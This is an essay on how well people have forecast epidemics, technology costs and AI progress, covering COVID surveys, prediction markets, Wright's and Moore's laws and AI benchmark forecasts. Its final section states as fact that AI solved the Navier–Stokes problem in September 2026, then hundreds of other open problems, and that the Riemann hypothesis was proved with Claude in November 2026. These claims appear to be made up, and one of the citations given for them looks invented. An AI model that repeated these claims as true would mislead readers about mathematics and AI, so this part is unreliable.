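Early in the pandemic, people who forecast from their own judgement mostly predicted totals that were far too low. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians recruited through social media, so they may not represent the people advising the government. Both groups predicted totals for the end of the year and gave ranges they were 75% sure would contain the answer.

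| Question about the UK in 2020 | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Outcome | Experts whose range missed | Laypeople whose range missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 64% | 90% |
| Infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 | 43% | 80% |

Only 25% of the ranges should have missed the true value. The experts had a fairly good idea of how deadly the virus was but underestimated how many people would catch it. Laypeople underestimated infections by much more, but they also overestimated how deadly the virus was. These errors partly cancelled out, so their median forecast of deaths was not much worse than the experts'. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a British survey from March 2020 in which health workers also did better than the general public, though both groups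 underestimated the pandemic. Recchia and colleagues mention a German survey from the middle of that month, where the death toll passed the median forecast for the whole year after 16 days.

Experts sometimes overestimate epidemics, too. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Only 37% of the forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven "best case" forecasts were too high. The emergency response may explain some of this, since it was meant to prevent the deaths being forecast.

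People do much better when they forecast a few weeks ahead and their forecasts are combined. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that a crowd of researchers and volunteers had 11% less error than the ensemble of models when predicting cases two weeks ahead, but 26% more when predicting deaths, possibly because models are good at estimating deaths from earlier cases, while people can take account of news about restrictions. A British follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, found that the crowd and the ensemble were roughly equal on both cases and deaths.

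Local knowledge gave experts no clear advantage over mathematical models in forecasting an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, interviewed 15 experts, many of them working in the area, between late 2019 and early 2020. The experts estimated the probability that cases in each health zone would reach various thresholds the following month. Their combined forecasts had Brier scores similar to those of two models, but the models were better at ranking zones by risk. For December, the experts gave one zone a 72% chance of at least two cases, and it had none. For January, they gave another zone no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22.

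Crowds can also handle a wider range of disease questions. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) had 562 volunteers forecast the answers to 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. The combined forecasts were well calibrated and beat every individual. More recently, forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people post probabilities without betting money, expected the H3N2 type of flu to make up 84% of influenza A cases in the 2025–26 US season (*Respiratory Outlook Update December 2025*, 2025). It made up about 87% of the sequences that the CDC reported, but early data from the season had already suggested that H3N2 would dominate.

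Forecasts of a whole season from the preceding summer are less reliable. In August 2025 the CDC expected the winter's combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV, another common respiratory virus, to be within 20% of the previous winter's. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the peak was 15% lower, so the forecast was correct. But the agency had also expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to or higher than the previous winter's, and it was less than half as high.

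### Prediction markets for disease

Prediction markets ought to have some advantages over models, since traders can react to news at once and lose money when they are wrong. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, tested this on two kinds of contract on Polymarket:

- **Flu.** In 16 weekly markets from January to May 2026, traders bet on which range the season's cumulative US hospitalisation rate would fall into. Dudley and Magdaleno compared the prices with FluSight's individual models and its ensemble.
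- **Measles.** In monthly markets, traders bet on whether the cumulative number of US cases would reach various thresholds. No expert ensemble exists for measles, so the comparison was with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past counts.

The markets were less accurate in both comparisons. On flu, they ranked between about the 14th and 23rd percentile of the FluSight models, depending on the measure, and the ensemble beat them on every measure. On measles, ARIMA beat the markets every month from January to April 2026, and its average score on one measure was about 34% better. ARIMA used only past case counts, which every trader could also look up.

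A weak forecaster can still be useful by knowing something that a stronger one doesn't. To check for this, Dudley and Magdaleno mixed the two flu forecasts:

combined forecast = *α* × ensemble + (1 − *α*) × market.

They then looked for the value of *α* that would have given the best score. On two of their three measures, including the Brier score, it was 1, which gives the market no weight. On the third, giving the market a weight of 18% improved the score by less than 1%, which could easily be chance. They chose these weights with hindsight, which should have made a positive weight for the market more likely.

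Dudley and Magdaleno suggest several reasons for the failure. Few people trade on disease: a typical week's flu market attracted $15,000 to $25,000, while the 2024 US presidential election attracted about $3.7 billion in total. Traders probably know less epidemiology than the FluSight teams. They also have to predict a quantity over a short period, whereas markets have mostly succeeded at questions such as who will win an election. Some prices were clearly wrong. A cumulative total cannot fall, yet traders in the first flu market put nearly 8% of the probability on totals below the one already recorded. That share later fell to around 1% but never reached zero. A one-cent price on an impossible outcome may not be worth correcting, but an error of 8% suggests that hardly any informed traders were paying attention.

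The study covers one platform, two diseases and less than a full flu season, so it can't show that disease markets would fail if more people used them. Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's score over its whole life, which they argue helps the market because late prices reflect newer data. But the average also includes early prices, some of which may predate the models' forecasts, so the comparison may favor the markets less than they think. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a market's success in politics will carry over to other subjects.

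### From outbreak to pandemic

By the end of January 2020, some specialists had seen the danger that the outbreak in Wuhan could spread around the world. On 17 January, when officials had confirmed 41 cases in the city, a team at Imperial College London used the few cases found abroad to estimate that about 1,700 people there had already fallen ill. On 31 January, a day after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, researchers in Hong Kong warned that major cities worldwide could soon have self-sustaining outbreaks.

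Good general forecasters could still miss the spread of COVID-19. On 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later. It did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.94. At the time there were about 75,000 cases, nearly all in China, where new infections were falling. Extrapolating the recent trend, which is usually a good habit, failed here because outbreaks elsewhere were only starting to grow.

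In late February, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch probably overshot when he predicted that 40% to 70% of people worldwide would catch the virus within about a year. On 25 February, two weeks before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC correctly told Americans to expect the virus to spread in their communities, and said the question was when rather than if.

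These examples can't show how well experts in general forecast the pandemic, because people remember the warnings that came true. A fair test would need forecasts collected from a fixed group before the outcome was clear. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes weekly surveys of US disease modellers, but the surveys began only in mid-February.

Later alarms haven't provided a much better test. After H5N1 bird flu spread among US dairy cattle in 2024 and infected farm workers, Metaculus forecasters estimated that the country would record about 78 human cases of H5 flu over 2024 and 2025, with a range of 69 to 97. The total was just over 70. But judging by the low end of their range, most of those cases were probably already known, and the more important question was whether the virus would start spreading between people. By June 2025 it had not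 done so in the US, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025). We can't learn much from that about who judged the risk well, because a year without a pandemic is almost as likely if the chance of one is 5% as if it is 2%.

During the 2022 mpox outbreak, researchers asked experts to predict total US cases and deaths. Munday and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet evaluated the predictions.

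### When the next pathogen will emerge

Forecasters have little except base rates to help them predict the emergence of a new disease. Ebola epidemics have occurred every 12 to 24 months on average since 1976. If they start at random, about every 18 months on average, the chance of at least one starting in the next year is about 49%, but the chance for any particular month is only about 5%. Conflict forecasters have the same difficulty with new wars, but new diseases have more possible starting places, and some of the pathogens are unknown.

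The base rate for pandemics is much less certain. The flu pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, plus COVID-19, make five in about 108 years, which implies roughly a 21% chance of at least one in any five-year period. Leaving out 2009, which was mild, lowers this to 17%, and adding HIV raises it to 24%. Death tolls differ so widely that their average is a poor guide to the next pandemic's toll. The rate may also be changing as people travel more, farm more animals and get better at stopping outbreaks early. A health ministry can use such figures to decide how much to spend on vaccine factories, but can't tell from them which year it will need the factories.

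## How well have past technologies been forecast?

The past trend of an existing technology is a fairly good guide to how fast it will get cheaper or better. In energy, extending trends has worked better than asking experts. People have mostly been poor at predicting when a new invention will arrive, how quickly it will be adopted and what it will be used for.

### Grading old predictions

Several researchers have counted how many old predictions about technology came true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the equipment armies would have by around 2020. The statements came from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged them.

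*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked predictions that gave a date for a technological event. Kott and Perconti also cite Parente and Anderson-Parente, who in 2011 revisited 1981 predictions about mental health care.

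| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 military technologies | 20–30 years | A tested system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | Eight judges rated the forecast "okay" or better on average | about 45% |
| 18 developments in mental health care | 30 years | The development happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
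| Dated technology events | 11 years or more | The event happened close to the predicted date | 14% |

The success rates differ so much partly because the researchers defined success differently. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a device would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2008. Kott and Perconti would have counted this as a success, because the device existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure, because they allowed an error of only six years either way, or 30% of the 20-year horizon. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

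Kott and Perconti also set a low bar for saying a technology had arrived. One fully tested system anywhere in the world was enough, even if no army used it, and half-right statements got partial credit. Some of the statements they scored contradict each other. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another predicted no such guns on any ground or air vehicle. Including both almost guarantees that one of the two will count as a success. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti deleted caveats from the original statements and scored claims that a technology was possible as firm predictions, which probably lowered the success rate.

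The result for mental health care is weak evidence of skill. The forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time, and many of the developments may have been easier to predict than a coin toss.

None of these success rates shows how much better the forecasters did than a simple baseline. Partly for this reason, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that we can learn little from the studies he found of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and many old forecasts are too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988.

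In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser tentatively concludes that Kahn and Wiener expected 90% to 95% of the innovations they forecast to happen. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than if they had always said 50%.

In three of the studies, forecasts about computers and related technologies were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for technologies that collect, process or disrupt information and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found better forecasts for computers and robots than for other technologies. Because the three teams judged different forecasts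 by different rules, their agreement is more informative than any single success rate. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip company Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

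cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(*μt*),

where *μ* is the rate of change, and is negative when the cost is falling. If a product costs $100 and its cost falls by 10% a year, it will cost $90 after one year, $81 after two and about $35 after ten.

Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 work on aeroplane production, relates cost to cumulative output (the total number of units ever made) rather than to time. Each doubling of cumulative output reduces the cost by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20% and a plane costs $100,000 when the industry has built 1,000 of them, it will cost $80,000 after 2,000 and $64,000 after 4,000. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

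If Wright's law is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by paying companies to build more of it, whereas if Moore's law is right, the cost will fall at the same rate however much companies build.

It is hard to tell from past data which law is right. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

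Wright's law and Moore's law give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. For example, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that battery prices fall by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production grows by about 60% a year. At that rate, production doubles about every 18 months, so Wright's law predicts that prices will fall by about 20% a year. Moore's law, fitted to the same prices, would predict the same decline. The two forecasts will differ only once production stops growing so steadily.

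### How errors grow with the horizon

A trend line is much more useful if it comes with a good estimate of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, provide one by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In this model, shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, their expected cost in every later year is also 10% higher than it would otherwise have been.

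To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond calculate the average yearly change over the past *m* years and extend it *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error is then roughly

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from estimating the drift imperfectly, since a small error in the yearly change adds up over many years. More past data reduces the second term but not the first.

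They applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of the cost had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, with shocks of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15 per watt.
2. The expected squared error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.58. Its square root, the typical error, is about 0.76.
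3. In real data, a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Allowing for this, as Farmer and Lafond do in a longer formula, raises the typical error to about 1.03.
4. An error of 1.03 in the logarithm means that the cost could easily be 2.8 times higher or lower than the central forecast. The model therefore gives about a two-thirds chance that panels will cost between $0.05 and $0.42 per watt in 2030.
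5. For panels to be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, the forecast would have to be wrong by 1.7, or about 1.65 typical errors. The chance of this is about 5%.

For 2023, ten years in, the same forecast implied a cost of about $0.30 per watt, or roughly $0.34 in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the actual cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars. A no-change forecast would have been about $0.91.

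Solar power is only one technology, and people already knew in 2013 that its costs were falling quickly. Farmer and Lafond provide stronger evidence by testing their model on past data. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew with the horizon about as their model predicted. But they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the tests probably make trend extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it was.

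The model also helps to explain why computing has been easier to forecast. Transistor costs have had larger shocks than solar costs, so a 17-year forecast of them from the same amount of past data could easily be wrong by a factor of five. But transistor costs have fallen so quickly that a factor of five represents only about three years of progress, while the typical error for solar panels, a factor of 2.8, represents about ten. A forecaster can therefore predict when transistors will reach a given cost much more precisely than when solar panels will, even though the cost of transistors in a given year is harder to predict.

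### Experts and trend lines in energy

Most technology forecasts come from expert opinion rather than statistical models. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both on the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, using experts' past forecasts and the forecasts that Moore's and Wright's laws would have given. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer. But both approaches underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that the technologies were related and that the study covered only one period, so its results may not apply to other fields.

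Experts have often been too pessimistic about clean energy costs. Between 2015 and 2020, the cost of wind power fell far faster than experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be half what the earlier group had predicted. For batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of expert forecasts that pointed to prices of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024.

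Solar power is the best-known case of this pessimism. Energy models used for climate policy have long overestimated the costs of renewable energy and underestimated how much of it people would install, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* reported that many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. Baumgärtner and Farmer argue that people could have predicted the fall in solar costs much earlier by extending the trend. A few researchers did, but they received little attention.

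Experts have been too optimistic about other technologies. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by a factor of about three. So experts were not simply biased against new technology, but seem to have given too little weight to each technology's cost record. Similarly, the political experts in Tetlock's early tournaments did worse than a rule that extended recent trends.

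Experts may be more useful when forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each project needs custom design. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its costs will fall. When they tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. The method could help with technologies that are too new to have a cost trend of their own, though this test covered only three technologies.

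### When trends change

The total cost of a technology can follow a steady trend even when its components follow different ones. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total and slow its decline. They therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. They expect solar power, for which both kinds of cost are falling, to reach about $8 by 2050.

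Even the solar forecast depends on which law continues to hold. If solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, costs would then fall more slowly too, and solar power would cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050 rather than $8.

Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching payloads into space has followed Wright's law closely, but has fallen faster with each doubling of cumulative production since about 2010. Someone who extended the earlier trend would have expected costs to fall more slowly than they did.

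For young technologies, there may be too little data to choose a sensible trend. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Forecasts of their cost differ widely depending on whether forecasters assume that a company learns from every electrolyser built or only from similar ones, even with the same learning rate.

Progress in individual products is also less smooth than a long-run trend suggests. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million records of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked the best products on sale each year and looked for bursts of progress, defined as improvements of more than about 26%. Of these bursts, 78% lasted only one year.

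They then tried to predict the next advance for 204 capabilities. Adding data on product mix and competition between manufacturers did not improve on forecasts based on past advances alone. Other data, such as prices and sales, might help. For now, a forecaster may know roughly how good memory chips will be in ten years without knowing which year will bring the next big improvement.

### Inventions, adoption and uses

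Nobody can extend the trend of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Muehlhauser's list of Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecasts includes business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. Computers, communications satellites and lasers all existed by 1967, when the forecasts were published. The worst-rated forecasts include human hibernation, which nobody has ever achieved.

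But another of the worst-rated forecasts was that people would use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Nuclear explosives had existed for more than 20 years, and the US government was already testing them for digging. Kahn and Wiener were wrong about whether people would want to use them.

*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars is especially hard to project because it depends on non-technical factors that vary between countries. Price is only one influence on a household's decision to replace its boiler, so an accurate cost forecast does not guarantee an accurate sales forecast.

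Some evidence suggests that adoption can be forecast better than this implies. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast, a long-running project that predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reported average errors of one to three years for forecasts made ten years ahead. However, the project seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%, so the grading could have been generous.

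In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects on society. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and the predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technologies themselves. Specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

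## How well has AI progress been forecast?

People have forecast AI's test scores fairly well a year ahead. They have done worse at forecasting AI companies' revenue, and much worse at forecasting when AI would prove important new theorems. Most of the errors since 2021 have been underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

The test scores come from benchmarks, which are sets of problems that researchers give to successive AI models. Forecasters can extend the trend in these scores, as they can with the price of solar panels, but a milestone such as the first bestselling novel by an AI has no trend to extend.

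### The researcher surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers who had published at two leading conferences when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as people do. About 21% of them (352 people) answered. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the answers about seven years later. The median dates were exactly right for winning at professional poker (2019) and writing a high-school history essay (2023). By Alexander's count, the dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, though his table seems to show seven or eight that were too early. The only milestone AI failed to reach by the date the experts were 90% sure of was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

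Grace asked the same questions in 2022, mostly of different people, and the new forecasts were far less accurate. AI reached nine milestones before the median forecast date and none after it. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey, reached five of the nine milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

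Alexander suspects that many respondents gave dates that sounded reasonable instead of working them out. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50 years away. The typical predicted date was three years later in the second survey than in the first. It would have been six years later if respondents had always placed tasks the same distance away, and unchanged if they had kept to their original dates. The good result in 2016 may therefore be partly due to luck.

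The wording of the question also changed the answers a great deal. In 2016 the median forecast was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2138 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they have been unstable. The first date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### The 2021 forecasts of MATH and MMLU

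In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would reach on several benchmarks. Two of these were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects such as law and medicine. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best MATH score to be 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%.

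When the forecast was made, the best MATH score was about 7%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double within a year, but it rose sevenfold. Steinhardt later said that these forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough. But he had also consulted some forecasters who specialised in AI, and the results surprised them too. The predictions in his next contest, which covered 2023, were again too low.

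### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results. Almost three-quarters of the participants said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so they were not typical members of the public.

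The last column compares the error of the median forecast with that of a no-change forecast.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error against no-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% lower |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% lower |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% lower |
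| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% lower |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% lower |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% lower |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | more than five times higher |

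A no-change forecast is a weak baseline for a field that moves this fast, so the benchmark forecasts look somewhat more skilful than they were. The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

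The forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because they expected companies to train their models to do well on it. They predicted too low a score on Cybench, partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which might draw attention to their models' usefulness for hacking. Epoch AI adds that some forecasters had not extrapolated the benchmark's existing trend.

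The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure for revenue. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even from the correct figure. Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of these ranges did, compared with 58% for revenue.

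They did no better on three questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. The median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

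### The expert panel and the surge of 2026

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

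That summer the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. The public expected 27%, 38% and 50%. The score at the end of 2025 was about 40%, just inside the range that the typical expert considered most likely. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, compared its forecasts and several others with the results. His article, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. The typical expert had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

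Part of the jump may come from a change in the test. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and some correct answers may have been marked wrong before then. But AI also exceeded forecasts on other benchmarks. Todd predicted that the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public. The best model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

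The panel also forecast time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An 80% time horizon of three hours means a model succeeds four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October thought this was on track.

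### Doublings and straight lines

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that progress on many benchmarks looks steady only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

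Suppose the best score on a benchmark doubles every six months. A forecaster who has seen only the first two scores draws a straight line through them:

| Months since the first score | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| Straight-line forecast | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |

The forecast is only two points too low after one year, so the forecaster may not notice the error, but after two years it is 22 points too low.

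Scores can't keep doubling, because they can't exceed 100%. Forecasters can instead extend the trend in the odds, the ratio of solved problems to unsolved ones. A rise from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, and so does a rise from 50% to 98%. If the odds grow at a steady rate, the score climbs slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

The choice of scale explains only a little of the forecasting error on FrontierMath. The best score was 19% in April 2025 and 40.7% in December. A straight line through these two points reaches about 65% in September 2026, and constant percentage growth in the odds reaches about 70%. Both are far below the actual score of 94%, so progress must have sped up, unless corrections to the test account for the whole difference.

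### Mathematical breakthroughs

The largest errors have been about when AI would do original mathematics. In the 2016 survey, the median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022, the median had moved to 2037. Todd reports that in a further survey in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by mid-2025.

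In September 2026, 28 years earlier than forecast, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). Mathematicians have also resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem, with substantial help from AI (Brune and van Erven, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, 2026).

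The LEAP panel had considered a similar question in mid-2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027, rising to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd's estimate for 2027 was 7%.

Many of the more sceptical panellists cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the median expert's forecasts. The base rate was a poor guide because it came from a period when only humans were working on the problems.

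Some panellists also gave a low number because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They thought the question could hardly resolve by 2027, however good AI became. The 10% therefore probably understates how likely the experts thought a proof was.

Other sceptics doubted that existing kinds of AI could solve a Millennium Problem at all. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current models could apply known techniques but seemed incapable of creative work. Those who gave higher probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or 18 months. Murphy and colleagues found that the sceptics mostly ignored this remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. His estimate was only a couple of months off the date when AI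 first solved one.

AI progress has surprised even people who followed the field closely. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year, which she scored that August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given about a 20% chance that AI could write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she judged that they had exceeded this prediction in spirit. Some readers doubted that AI could explain the results well enough to write the paper alone.

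Cotra's other predictions were more accurate. AI made roughly the expected progress on producing videos and organising events, and was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She graded the predictions herself, with help from two AI models. She also chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks makes them easier for AI too.

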